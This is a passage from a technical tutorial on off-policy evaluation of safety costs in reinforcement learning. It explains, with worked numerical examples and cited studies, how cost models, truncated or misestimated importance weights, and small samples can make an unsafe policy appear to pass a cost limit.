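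Analysts can try to recalibrate a rebalanced model, but *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of rebalancing methods, cites simulations in which recalibration did not always repair the damage. None of the 71 experimental studies the survey covers reported whether the predicted probabilities were accurate.

### Dangerous cases pooled with harmless ones

A model can correctly predict the average cost in the file and still be wrong about the cases the new policy will encounter. In the day-and-night version of the example, A costs 0.02 by day and 0.38 at night. Suppose the old policy's designers suspected this, so 95% of its uses of A were by day. A model without time of day as a feature predicts the average over those uses, 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.38 = 0.038. It therefore predicts a cost of 0.019 for the new policy, whose true cost is 0.10, and more records of the same kind would not correct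 the error.

The correction can fix this error if the old system stored the probability of each action it took. The few records of A at night then each get a weight of 500, because the old policy took A in only one night-time decision in a thousand. If nobody stored those probabilities or the time of day, the analysts can only give every record of A a weight of 50. The model's errors on those records average to zero, so the correction adds nothing and the doubly robust estimate is also 0.019. A missing feature can therefore make both the model and the weights wrong about the same decisions.

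If the old policy had instead used A almost entirely at night, the pooled prediction would be 0.362, and the model would overestimate the new policy's cost. The model is therefore most likely to underpredict when the old policy used a risky action only where it was safest, as a careful doctor uses a dangerous drug.

Rare events also make missing features more likely. King and Zeng observed that researchers who worry about having too few events collect huge numbers of records with only a few, often poorly measured, variables. Their example has 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, with 1,042 at war. They recommend collecting all the events but only a small sample of the non-events, correcting for the sampling, and spending the savings on better variables.

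### Actions that the old policy avoided

When the file contains no record of an action, its predicted cost depends entirely on the form of the model. Suppose the probability of an accident is 0.001 times the cube of a vehicle's speed, in some unit, and the old policy drove equally often at speeds of 1, 2 and 3. A straight line fitted to these records predicts an accident probability of 0.064 at a speed of 6, but the true probability is 0.216. The line's errors are at most 0.004 at the recorded speeds, but it underpredicts at high speeds because the risk rises faster and faster. If the risk levelled off instead, the line would overpredict, as it does in Seaman and Vansteelandt's example.

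If the old policy's designers avoided high speeds because they expected accidents there, the records come from lower speeds, where risk is low and barely changes with speed, and most models extend that pattern to high speeds.

In problems with many steps, the critic has to extrapolate even during fitting, because the records may not include the action that the new policy would take next. *VOCE* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as a central difficulty in learning safe policies from fixed data. Its bound on sampling error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records of the same state and action. In the two-action example, B has 99 times as many records as A, so the bound for A is about ten times as wide. The bound covers errors in both directions, so it does not imply that the critic will underpredict.

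*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains why such errors are worse in a cost critic than in a reward critic. A reward critic can lead to good choices as long as it ranks actions correctly, but a cost critic's predictions must also be the right size because the algorithm compares them with a limit.

Some methods err toward caution instead. *V-OCBF* (2025), which learns safety filters from recorded data, warns that fitting a filter to the average recorded outcome makes it too conservative, because the filter then reflects what the policy that generated the data would do in each state, even if a better action was available. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) describes a critic that deliberately overestimates the cost of unsafe and unfamiliar actions.

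### Costs recorded late or once per episode

So far we have assumed that the recorded costs are correct, but they are often incomplete because harm such as a complication after surgery can take months to appear. Suppose half of the accidents that A causes are discovered only after the analysts finish collecting data. The average recorded cost of A is then 0.10 instead of 0.20. A model fitted perfectly to these records estimates the new policy's cost at 0.05, exactly the limit, so the policy passes. The correction cannot help, even with exact weights, because it compares the model with the same incomplete records.

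A different problem arises when the records show only the total cost of an episode, such as one journey. Suppose each episode has 100 decisions, and the analysts divide its total cost equally among them. The old policy takes A about once per episode, so equal division spreads nearly all of A's harm over the other decisions. The average cost assigned to a use of A is then about 0.004, and to a use of B about 0.002, even though B is harmless. These figures add up to the correct total for the old policy, but they give an estimate of 0.003 per decision for the new policy, when the true cost is 0.10.

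Sparse labels can also assign the whole cost to the last step. A safety driver who stops a car marks the moment of danger, but not the earlier decisions that led to it. Fitting the critic should in principle pass the cost back to those decisions, one step per round. If fitted Q evaluation starts from a critic that predicts zero everywhere, after 20 rounds the critic covers only the costs of the next 20 steps. Small losses of signal in each round also compound. If every round passes on 95% of the signal, less than 8% remains after 50 steps, before any discounting.

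Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, tested a remedy for this problem on two simulated tasks, driving a car along a busy highway and moving a robot arm to a target near a spherical hazard. For each task, they recorded 5,000 episodes from policies trained without regard to safety. An automatic monitor ended each unsafe episode at its first violation, such as the car coming within 0.2 units of another vehicle, and the only cost label was a 1 at that point.

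The method first trains a model to predict, from the steps of an episode so far, whether the episode will end in a violation. The cost of each step is the change in that prediction. If the predicted risk jumps from 0.1 to 0.6 when the car changes lanes, the lane change receives a cost of 0.5. The last step's cost is set so that all the costs add up to the original label, which keeps each episode's total correct even when the predictions are poor. The redistribution provably leaves each policy's expected total cost unchanged, so the same policies satisfy the limit. However, the proof adds up costs without discounting. With γ = 0.99, moving a cost of 1 from step 100 to step 50 would raise its discounted value from 0.37 to 0.61.

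The critic trained on the original labels predicted costs near zero everywhere except at the point of violation, even when the car was dangerously close to other vehicles. With redistributed costs, the predictions rose gradually as the car approached traffic. Gelo and colleagues report that violation rates fell about fivefold across the two tasks, with no statistically significant loss of reward. The improvement on the highway task also held when they shifted the labels by up to 15 steps or reversed a random 20% of them.

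For each method, Gelo and colleagues trained three policies at each of five cost limits and reported the one with the fewest violations in 1,000 test episodes. An organisation that cannot run its policies could not select one this way. The experiment measured how often the policies violated the constraint but did not compare the critic's predictions with true costs, so the maps of predicted cost are its main evidence of underprediction. They add that their method finds situations that tend to precede violations, which are not always the actions that cause them.

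### Why ordinary validation misses the error

Analysts usually test a model on records that they kept out of the fitting. Those records also come from the old policy, so they contain few of the decisions that matter. In the two-action example, the model's prediction for A is 0.18 too low. Its excess squared error, meaning the error beyond that of a perfect model, is

Under the old policy: 0.01 × 0.18² ≈ 0.0003

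Under the new policy: 0.50 × 0.18² ≈ 0.016

The error is fifty times larger under the new policy because that policy takes A fifty times as often. Even a perfect model would have a squared error of 0.0016 on the old policy's records, since nobody can predict which uses of A will end in an accident. The underpredicting model's squared error is about 0.0019, and an analyst who doesn't know the lowest achievable error has no reason to find that alarming.

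Comparing the model directly with a better one is not always enough either. About a quarter of the time, the model that predicts 0.02 for A has a smaller squared error on a test file of 1,000 records than one that predicts the true 0.20. This happens whenever fewer than 11% of the uses of A in the file ended in accidents, which is common when the file contains only about ten uses.

Other popular measures are even less sensitive to underprediction. A rule that never predicts an accident has an accuracy of about 99.8% on the old policy's decisions. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases by risk, is about 0.996 for both the underpredicting model and the perfect one, because both rank A above B.

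The model in the example predicts 4 accidents in the 20,000 records used for fitting, but there were 40. Comparing the average prediction with the average recorded cost would reveal this error. With a small change in the fitting method, however, the same check would no longer reveal a problem. Puhr and colleagues applied ridge regression without penalizing the constant term, which makes the average prediction match the records. If the analysts did the same here and kept the penalty of 1,800 on the difference between A and B, the model would predict about 0.022 for A and 0.002 for B. Its average prediction on the old records would be 0.002, matching the observed average, and its estimate for the new policy would be 0.012.

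## Truncated and misestimated weights

With the exact weight of 50 for action A, the correction removes the cost model's error on average, even when the model is badly wrong. Analysts often use a smaller weight, either because they cap all weights or because they do not know how often the old policy took A. If the model underpredicts cost, the estimate then still omits part of what the model missed.

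### Why analysts truncate weights

A weight can be extremely large because the old policy's probability is in its denominator. In the two-action example, one accident in a file of 1,000 records adds 50/1,000 = 0.05 to the importance-weighted estimate, which equals the entire limit. If weights are capped at 10, it adds 0.01.

Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues point out in *Double Clipping* (2023) that weighted estimates can be very noisy even with industrial amounts of data, especially if the old policy almost always takes the same action. An operator could keep the weights small by making the old policy more random, but users would have a worse experience. Truncation avoids this drawback and needs no cost model, which is why it remains popular.

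The problem is worse over many steps, because the weights for each step are multiplied together. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) simulated 100,000 runs of a simplified mountain-car problem, in which a car with a weak engine has to climb out of a valley. They scaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1, but a weighted return could in principle reach about 2.5 billion. The largest they saw was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

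### Truncation lowers the average

Let U be the ceiling, so that the weight in use is min(w, U). The average error of the importance-weighted estimate is then

E_μ[ min(w,U) · c ] − E_μ[ w · c ] = E_μ[ 1{w > U} · (U − w) · c ]

where 1{w > U} equals 1 for records whose weight exceeds the ceiling and 0 for all others. Records at or below the ceiling cancel out. For the rest, U − w is negative and the cost c is never negative, so no record can push the average up. The estimate is too low on average whenever at least one truncated action has a positive expected cost.

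Lichtenberg and colleagues write the same error as an average over the new policy's decisions:

E_π[ 1{w > U} · (U/w − 1) · c̄(x,a) ]

In this form, each truncated action loses a fraction 1 − U/w of its cost. With a ceiling of U = 10 and a weight of w = 50, action A loses 80% of its cost. The error is 0.5 × (10/50 − 1) × 0.20 = −0.08, so the estimate averages 0.02 instead of 0.10.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) proves this for cumulative costs, in a test that uses a baseline policy's runs to judge a candidate policy. The test multiplies the weights along each run and caps the running product at the ceiling. The resulting "clip bias" is zero if no product exceeds the ceiling.

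If the system in the example faces the same choice at every step, the products soon exceed any modest ceiling. By the tenth step, the new policy has typically taken A about five times, so the product is about ten million. With a ceiling of 10, the estimated cost averages 0.02 at the first step and about 0.002 at the tenth, while the true cost is 0.10 at both.

### Cautious for rewards, dangerous for costs

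When the outcome is a reward, an estimate that is too low on average is useful. Thomas and colleagues wanted a 95% confidence lower bound on a new policy's return. Standard bounds become very loose when a single value could be huge, even if none turns out to be. They therefore truncated the weighted returns at a ceiling and computed the bound from the truncated values. Truncation can't raise the average, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the true one.

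In the mountain-car problem, the truncated lower bound was 0.154, close to the average of 0.191. The original bound, without truncation, was −129,703. In a simulator of online advertising built from a large company's website data, two million runs were enough for the method to show with 95% confidence that a new policy would attract more clicks than the old one.

A safety check needs an upper bound on the cost, but truncating the weights gives a lower bound. Even an upper bound on the truncated average can lie well below the true cost, unless the analysts add back the removed weight at the highest possible cost.

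Thomas and colleagues set aside a twentieth of the runs and used them to find the ceiling expected to give the highest lower bound. This method cannot simply be reversed for costs. An analyst who looked for the ceiling with the lowest upper bound on cost would choose zero, which makes every weighted cost zero and lets every policy pass.

The sign of the outcome is easy to overlook because papers use "cost" and "risk" in different ways. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) derives upper bounds on a policy's risk from shrunken weights, with a variant of truncation as one case and a smoother, logarithmic rule as another. Shrinking the weights moves the estimated risk towards zero. If losses are rewards with a minus sign, between −1 and 0, the estimate rises, which is cautious, but if losses are accident costs between 0 and 1, the estimate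 falls, which makes the policy look safer.

### The doubly robust estimate with a ceiling

In the doubly robust estimate, the model's error takes the place of the cost. The general error formula becomes

Average doubly robust estimate − J = E_π[ 1{w > U} · (U/w − 1) · (c̄(x,a) − ĉ(x,a)) ]

Decisions at or below the ceiling again contribute nothing to the shortfall. For A, the formula gives the same shortfall as before, 0.072, so the estimate averages 0.028.

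The correction still works in full for actions whose weights are below the ceiling. Suppose the model also predicted a cost of 0.10 for the harmless action B. The model-only estimate would rise to 0.06, but B's weight of 0.51 is far below the ceiling, so the correction would remove all of this new error on average. The doubly robust estimate would again be 0.028. For a ceiling to be safe, the model therefore needs to be accurate only for the truncated actions, though its predictions are least likely to be accurate for these.

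### Choosing a ceiling by mean squared error

Su and colleagues derived truncation from a bound on mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. If costs and predictions both lie between 0 and 1, the model's error on a record is at most 1. The bias is then at most the average of |ŵ − w|, and the variance is at most about the average of ŵ² divided by the number of records. To trade one off against the other, they choose the weight for each situation and action that minimises

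2λ · |ŵ − w| + ŵ²

where λ determines how much bias counts relative to variance. While ŵ is below w, a small increase in ŵ lowers the first term at a rate of 2λ and raises the second at a rate of 2ŵ. The best choice is therefore to raise ŵ until it reaches either λ or w, which gives ŵ = min(λ, w), or truncation with a ceiling of λ.

Their second rule is for cases where the model fits well. It replaces the worst-case error of 1 with a measure of the model's actual fit, and the function to minimise becomes λ(ŵ − w)² + w²ŵ². The solution is

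ŵ = λw / (w² + λ)

This rule is smoother than a ceiling, but the weight it applies starts to fall once the true weight exceeds √λ. With λ = 100, a true weight of 10 becomes 5, 50 becomes 1.9, and 500 becomes 0.2. So the actions that the old policy took most rarely, relative to the new one, get the least correction. In the example, the estimate would average 0.013, and any λ up to 2,000 would produce a false pass. The model would also appear to qualify for this rule, because it fits 99% of the records perfectly.

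Su and colleagues compared the two rules in 108 test conditions based on nine classification datasets. With the model-fitting method that suited shrinkage best, truncation had a significantly lower mean squared error in 55 conditions and the smooth rule in 29. With a model that predicted zero everywhere, the smooth rule had a significantly lower error in 51 conditions and truncation in 21. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) compared truncation with several smoother rules, including exponential smoothing, for learning new policies. It attributes the advantage of exponential smoothing more to the cautious objective used with it than to its smoothness.

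Mean squared error is a poor guide for choosing the ceiling in a safety check. The table shows the effect of different ceilings in the two-action example with 200 records, where the limit is 0.05 and the true cost is 0.10.

| Ceiling | Average estimate | Mean squared error | Average estimate against the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (model only) | 0.010 | 0.0081 | False pass |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.0061 | False pass |
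| 20 | 0.046 | 0.0068 | False pass |
| 30 | 0.064 | 0.0099 | Policy fails |
| 50 (no truncation) | 0.100 | 0.0240 | Policy fails |

All three ceilings that produce a false pass have a lower mean squared error than the two that lead to the policy's rejection. The error is lowest at a ceiling of about 12.6, where the estimate averages 0.033. An analyst who knew the mean squared error exactly and minimised it would therefore approve a policy with twice the permitted cost.

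In practice the analyst has to estimate the bias. Su and colleagues recommend computing three estimates of it from the file, taking the smallest, and choosing the setting with the lowest sum of squared bias and variance. In the example, about two thirds of 200-record files contain no accident. If such a file has two harmless uses of A, the most direct of the three estimates puts the size of the bias at 0.008 for a ceiling of 10, when it is really 0.072. The estimate also has the wrong sign, because the model seems to overpredict in a file without accidents.

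They also tried a more cautious version, which adds two standard errors to each bias estimate. It did best by a wide margin when an action's outcome was fixed, but considerably worse when outcomes were random, as accidents are, so they recommended the less cautious version.

The conflict between accuracy and safety weakens as the file grows, as long as the analysts keep adjusting the ceiling. With 1,000 records, the ceiling with the lowest mean squared error rises to about 31, and the average estimate of 0.067 is then over the limit.

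### Double clipping

Since the direction of the truncation error is known, Lichtenberg and colleagues tried to offset it. Their method, double clipping, also raises every weight below a floor of 1/L up to that floor:

ŵ = max( min(w, U), 1/L )

The ceiling lowers the average estimate and the floor raises it. In each of their 100 simulation runs, an old policy chose among eight actions for 300 rounds. They set L equal to U for simplicity. Double clipping had a smaller bias than ordinary truncation at the same ceiling, and a lower mean squared error overall.

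A floor on the weights would not help in the two-action example. It could raise only B's weight, and B is harmless, so a larger weight adds no cost. If actions that the new policy avoids were harmful, a floor would raise the estimate, but by an amount that depends on the harm those actions do. The missing cost comes from other actions, so the two amounts need not match.

As U and L both approach 1, every weight becomes 1 and the estimate becomes the old policy's average cost. In the example, that is 0.002, a fiftieth of the new policy's cost. Lichtenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for choosing U and L.

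### Wrong weights without a ceiling

Suppose the analysts believe that the old policy took A in 5% of cases, perhaps because an earlier version of it did. They compute a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10, although the correct weight is 50. The doubly robust estimate is 0.028, the same as with a ceiling of 10, but because nobody chose a ceiling, the analysts see no sign in the procedure that the weight is too small. If they instead underestimated the probability as 0.5%, the weight would be 100, the estimate would be 0.19, and the policy would fail.

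These errors multiply over several steps. If a run contains three uses of A, their weights should multiply to 125,000, but the analysts get 1,000. The estimate then includes less than 1% of any harm that follows the third use.

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the old policy's probabilities from the same file often gives a lower mean squared error than using the true ones. Suppose a file of 1,000 records happens to contain 15 uses of A instead of the expected ten, and three of them end in accidents. With the true weight of 50, the importance-weighted estimate is 3 × 50/1,000 = 0.15. Using A's observed frequency of 1.5% reduces the weight to 33.3 and the estimate to 0.10, which corrects for the chance surplus of A in the file.

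Hanna and colleagues proved that this estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate, as long as the family of fitted policies includes the old policy. Otherwise the weights can stay wrong however large the file is. A family that is too flexible can fit the noise in the file and make the estimate erratic. The usual remedy is to choose the model that best predicts held-out actions, but Hanna and colleagues' results with neural networks suggest that this model may not give the most accurate estimate of the policy's value.

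Another common variant, self-normalised weighting, divides the weighted costs by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, so the estimate can never exceed the largest cost in the file. With exact weights, the estimate approaches the true cost as the file grows, but in small files it is biased towards the old policy's cost. In the example, it averages only about 0.074 with 100 records.

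Self-normalisation also makes up for some of the weight that truncation removes. With a ceiling of 10, the average weight in the example is 0.6 instead of 1. Dividing the importance-weighted estimate by 0.6 raises it from 0.02 to 0.033, and dividing the doubly robust correction by 0.6 raises the doubly robust estimate from 0.028 to 0.04. Both estimates are still below the limit. In effect, the analysts assume that the missing decisions are as harmful as the average of those that remain, but the missing decisions are all uses of A.

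Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support*, note that self-normalised weighting is biased, so it can't be used with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for confidence bounds. They propose an alternative for cases where the old policy took actions that the new one never would. It discards the records of those actions and multiplies the weighted average of the rest by the known probability that a record is kept.

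This estimate is right on average if at least one relevant record exists. If none exists, they think little can be inferred and arbitrarily set the estimate to zero. Zero is the worst possible default in a safety check, because a policy would pass any limit when the file contains no information about it.

Actions that the old policy never took cause a similar problem. Thomas and colleagues prove that importance weighting omits exactly the part of the outcome that those actions produce. Their lower bound on return remains valid because omitting non-negative rewards cannot raise the estimate. An estimate of costs, however, may omit all of the harm. In the example, the importance-weighted estimate is zero if A never appears in the file.

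### Learned ratios for states and actions

Analysts who use occupancy ratios instead of products of weights have to learn those ratios from the data. One family of methods, DICE (stationary distribution correction estimation), can learn the ratios and a new policy together by maximising reward subject to a flow condition. This condition requires the new policy's share of time in each state to equal its share of starts there plus its share of arrivals from other states, with appropriate discounting.

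Recent versions train with a semi-gradient instead of the full gradient, ignoring how changing the learned function affects the value at the next state. This makes training more stable and has produced better policies on large problems. However, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting ratios no longer satisfy the flow condition. In the version they analysed, the method instead learns a policy correction, which is the new policy's probability of an action in a given state divided by the old policy's. This correction contains no information about how often the new policy reaches that state.

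A policy correction that accounts for changes in actions but not in how often states are visited can badly distort a cost estimate. Suppose the old policy spends 1% of its time in a dangerous state where every action costs 0.20. The new policy spends half its time there but takes the same actions in that state. The correct ratio is 50 because the new policy is there 50 times as often, but the policy correction is 1 because the actions are the same. The estimated cost is therefore 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 instead of 0.10. An algorithm that relies on this estimate would lower the multiplier λ on cost, because the policy appears well within the limit. If the new policy avoided a dangerous state that the old one visited often, the estimate would be too high.

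Kim and colleagues checked their proof on 300 random problems with 30 states and four actions each. Only the original full-gradient method and their own fix satisfied the flow condition. The semi-gradient version they had analysed and several related methods instead satisfied the condition for a policy correction.

They then estimated the returns of learned policies in three simulated robot tasks. The table gives the root-mean-square errors.

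| Task | Policy correction used as the ratio | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 90.6 | 20.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 87.6 | 26.4 |
| Walker2d | 111.6 | 9.2 |

These are unsigned errors in estimated rewards, so they do not show how often a cost estimate would be too low.

The repair keeps the policy correction and adds a second optimisation that uses the flow condition to find the missing ratio for each state. Multiplying this ratio by the policy correction gives the full occupancy ratio. The second optimisation applies a nonlinear function to an average, so replacing that average with a single record would introduce another bias. Kim and colleagues therefore train an extra function to estimate the average first.

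They built this into a learning algorithm called CORSDICE and tested it on 38 simulated tasks with cost limits. It kept its average cost below the limit in every task, and none of the five comparison methods did. COptiDICE, an earlier full-gradient method for constrained problems, exceeded the limit on average in all three groups of tasks.

For each method, Kim and colleagues reported the policy with the highest return among those that were safe in the simulator, or the least harmful policy if none were safe, so the selection again depended on trial runs.

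### More records do not remove the error

A confidence bound does not protect against weights that are too small. Suppose the analysts in the two-action example have 20,000 records and truncate all weights at 10. The records contain about 200 uses of A and 40 accidents. The doubly robust estimate is about 0.028, with a standard error of 0.003. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 0.033. The policy passes, although its true cost is 0.10, more than twenty standard errors above the estimate.

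A smaller file would have been safer. The table shows the result for files that contain the expected numbers of uses and accidents.

| Records | Estimate | Standard error | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.051 | Policy narrowly fails |
| 20,000 | 0.028 | 0.003 | 0.033 | False pass |
| 2,000,000 | 0.028 | 0.0003 | 0.0285 | False pass |

Adding records shrinks only the standard error. With exact weights and 20,000 records, the standard error would be five times as large, but the upper bound would be about 0.126 and the policy would fail.

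If the analysts raise the ceiling as the file grows, the error shrinks. With 20,000 records, the ceiling that minimises mean squared error is about 48.6, and the estimate averages 0.097. But if the weight is 10 because the logging probability was wrongly set at 0.05, the error doesn't come from a ceiling, so the analysts can't reduce it by raising one. The estimate, the standard error and the upper bound are the same as in the table, and only a better value for the logging probability would change them.

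## Why exact weights still miss rare costs in small samples

Even if the analysts know the logging probabilities exactly and leave the weights uncapped, the doubly robust estimate is right only on average over all the files the old policy could have produced, and the organisation has just one of them. If most of that average comes from a few records with very large weights, most files will contain none of those records and give an estimate that is too low. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) likewise notes that when auditors have only an agent's operating logs, large weights can make the estimate imprecise at their sample size.

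### Two hundred records

In the two-action example, the old policy causes one accident in 500 decisions on average, so the chance that a file of 200 records contains none is 0.998^200, or about 67%. A file without accidents typically has two harmless uses of A, each with a model error of −0.02, and the doubly robust estimate is

0.01 + (1/200) × 2 × 50 × (−0.02) = 0.01 − 0.01 = 0

The standard error, computed from the spread of the values in the file, is about 0.007. The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 0.012, less than a quarter of the limit, so the policy passes even though its true cost is 0.10.

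The table assumes that the file contains the expected two uses of A. If one of them had ended in an accident, the estimate would have been 0.25.

| Accidents in the file | Share of files | Estimate | Standard error | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.00 | 0.007 | 0.012 | False pass |
| 1 | 27% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.65 | Policy fails |
| 2 | 5% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1.07 | Policy fails |

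The remaining 1% of files contain three or more accidents. The estimates average 0.10 over all files, as they should, but hardly any file gives an estimate near 0.10.

The 200 records measure the new policy's accident rate about as precisely as letting the policy make four decisions and counting the accidents. Four such decisions would pass without an accident about 66% of the time, and few people would approve a policy on that basis.

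A distribution like this, with most values a little below the mean and a few far above it, is positively skewed. The skewness of an average over n independent records equals the skewness of a single value divided by √n. In the example, a single weighted cost is 50 with probability 0.002 and otherwise zero, so its skewness is about 22. The importance-weighted estimate therefore has a skewness of about 1.6 with 200 records and 0.16 with 20,000.

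### Why the confidence interval fails

The usual confidence interval assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution and that the standard error is about right. Both assumptions fail here. With 200 records, the true standard error is 0.155, but the standard error computed from a file without accidents is only 0.007. The estimate and its standard error are therefore too low in the same files. The nominal 95% upper bound falls below the true cost in 67% of files, when it should do so in 5%. A lower bound computed the same way falls above the true cost in fewer than one file in a thousand.

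The cost model contributes heavily to this, even though the weights are exact. Suppose it correctly predicted 0.20 for A. A file with two harmless uses of A would still give an estimate of zero, since 0.10 − (2 × 50 × 0.20)/200 = 0. But each harmless use would differ from its prediction by 0.20 instead of 0.02, so the standard error would be 0.07, the upper bound would be 0.116, and the policy would fail. Across all files, the policy would pass the upper-bound test less than 2% of the time. Harmless uses of A seem to confirm the underpredicting model, so the estimate appears to have little uncertainty.

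Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the estimated variance can be badly misleading. In one of their examples, the records are counts of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, weighted to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The quantity to estimate is the constant 1, so the estimate is the average weight and its correct value is known to be 1. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small as the number of records rose to a million, even at sample sizes where the estimate was still far from 1.

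They also prove a result about analysts who stop collecting data once the estimated variance falls below some tolerance. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the variance will probably have passed the test, and this size is the same for every pair of distributions, however far apart they are. Some pairs need far more data than that, so the test is unsound. For a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem's bound on the sample size is about 10^303, which is too large to matter in practice, but the coin example shows that the problem also arises at sizes people use.

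The usual response to this noise is to truncate the weights, which would make the estimates vary less but bring back the downward error described in the last section.

### A missed region of failures

A file with many failures can still give an estimate that is far too low if the failures are all of one kind. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved this for the simulation of rare failures. In such simulations, testers choose a sampling distribution that makes failures occur often, then weight the results back to natural conditions.

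In their example, a single input X follows a standard normal distribution. The system fails if X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, where γ is large and k lies between 0 and 3. The testers know only about the first region, so they draw samples from a normal distribution centred at γ. They weight each sample by the ratio of the natural density to the sampling density, which is exp(−γx + γ²/2). The weights are exact and the estimate is right on average.

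If γ = 3 and k = 0.5, failure means X ≥ 3 or X ≤ −1.5. The first region has a probability of 0.00135 and the second 0.0668, so the true failure probability is about 0.068. A draw from a distribution centred at 3 falls below −1.5 only about once in 294,000 times. In 97% of runs with 10,000 draws, the testers see no failures in the second region and report a failure probability of about 0.0014, one fiftieth of the true value. The standard error they measure is about 2% of their estimate, but the true standard error is about 13 times the true failure probability.

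The estimate is right on average only because it is far too high in the other 3% of cases. A sample below −1.5 has a weight of at least 8,100, and about 20,000 on average, so one such sample among 10,000 typically adds about 2 to the estimate, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

According to the theorem, the problem gets worse as failures become rarer. The true relative error (the variance of a single weighted sample divided by the squared mean) grows exponentially with γ. If the number of samples grows only polynomially in γ, the estimate still settles near the probability of the first region alone. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) sharpened the result in a later version, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, showing that with high probability the measured relative error grows only in proportion to γ, so testers would think their method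 efficient.

Arief and colleagues then tried common sampling methods on a two-dimensional problem with two such regions and failure probabilities as low as 10^−24. A version of the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the sampling distribution step by step towards the failures, found only one of the regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, even though their measured relative error was below 5% for most settings. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which approaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events, gave estimates 30–40% too low. Using two clusters in the cross-entropy method removed most of the error, but this required knowing how many to look for. Their remedy is a classifier that may label harmless cases as failures but never labels failures as harmless.

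In off-policy evaluation, the old policy serves as the sampling distribution, but nobody chose it to find failures. For example, in the day-and-night version of the two-action example, the old policy takes A mostly by day, when A is fairly safe, so the exact weights for A are about 26 by day and 500 at night. Daytime and night-time accidents each appear in about one in 5,300 records, but the night-time ones account for 95% of the new policy's cost.

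With 5,000 records, the chance of having no night-time accident in the file is 39%. About a quarter of files have at least one daytime accident and no night-time one. If such a file has exactly one daytime accident, the importance-weighted estimate is 26/5,000, or about 0.005, and the upper bound is 0.014. The analysts then have an accident in their data and a confidence interval, but the whole interval is well below the true cost of 0.10.

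### How many records are enough

The chance that a file contains no accidents depends only on the expected number of accidents in it. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. If q is the probability of the event in the sampled data, n is the number of records, and n·q tends to c, the estimate is exactly zero with probability tending to e^(−c). In the two-action example with 200 records, c is 0.4 and the chance is e^(−0.4), or 67%. It is 37% with 500 records and 14% with 1,000, and falls to 5% only with about 1,500. When the file contains no accidents, the doubly robust estimate is whatever the model and the harmless records give, rather than zero.

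The file therefore needs about 3/q records to have a 95% chance of containing at least one accident. If A caused only one accident per thousand uses, each with a cost of 200, the file would need about 300,000 records.

Seeing one accident is not enough for an accurate estimate, and the accidents in the file must also resemble those the new policy would cause. Chatterjee and Diaconis express the required sample size through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here it is the average logarithm of the weight, with the average over the new policy's decisions:

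D = E_π[ log w ]

They showed that a sample of about e^D is necessary and sufficient, as long as log w stays close to its average. For the probability of a rare event, they replace the new policy's distribution with its distribution given that the event has happened. In the two-action example, e^D is about 5 for the policies as a whole but 500 for accidents. In the day-and-night version, it is about 4,300 for accidents. A file can therefore be large enough to estimate common quantities but far too small to estimate harm.

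Chatterjee and Diaconis left a range of sample sizes around e^D undecided, and Beh and colleagues closed this gap with an exact condition. It uses the weight of an accident divided by the overall probability of an accident under the new policy. The ratio of the estimate to the true value approaches 1 if and only if this quotient is negligible compared with the sample size n for nearly all accidents that the new policy would cause. For A the quotient is 50/0.10 = 500. At night it is 500/0.10 = 5,000, and the few daytime accidents, with a quotient of about 260, barely matter.

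Other work instead uses the average squared weight, which is closely related to the chi-square divergence. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that estimates of bounded quantities are accurate if n is much larger than this average, and connects it to the effective sample size, a common measure of how much information remains after weighting. The average squared weight is about 25 in the two-action example, so 200 records have an effective sample size of about 8. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) constructs quantities whose estimates have large errors with high probability when the sample is too small. The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it would be the same whether A caused an accident one time in five or one time in a thousand.

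### Longer runs

When the weights multiply along a run, the divergence adds up over the steps, so the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the system in the two-action example faces the same choice at every step, D is about 1.6 per step, and e^D is about ten million runs for ten steps and about 10^14 for twenty. These are only orders of magnitude, since the weights vary widely around their typical size. A calculation based on the variance of the weights would give 10^14 runs for just ten steps, which illustrates Chatterjee and Diaconis's point that the variance often exaggerates how much data is needed.

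Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) proved in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that the weight of a run from the old policy and its weighted return almost surely go to zero as the run gets longer, although the average weight stays at 1. In the two-action example, 90% of ten-step runs from the old policy never use A, and each has a weight of about 0.001. A typical run of the new policy uses A five times, and the old policy produces such a run about once in 42 million. Nearly every file therefore gives an estimated cost close to zero for the later steps, unless a cost model supplies the estimate.

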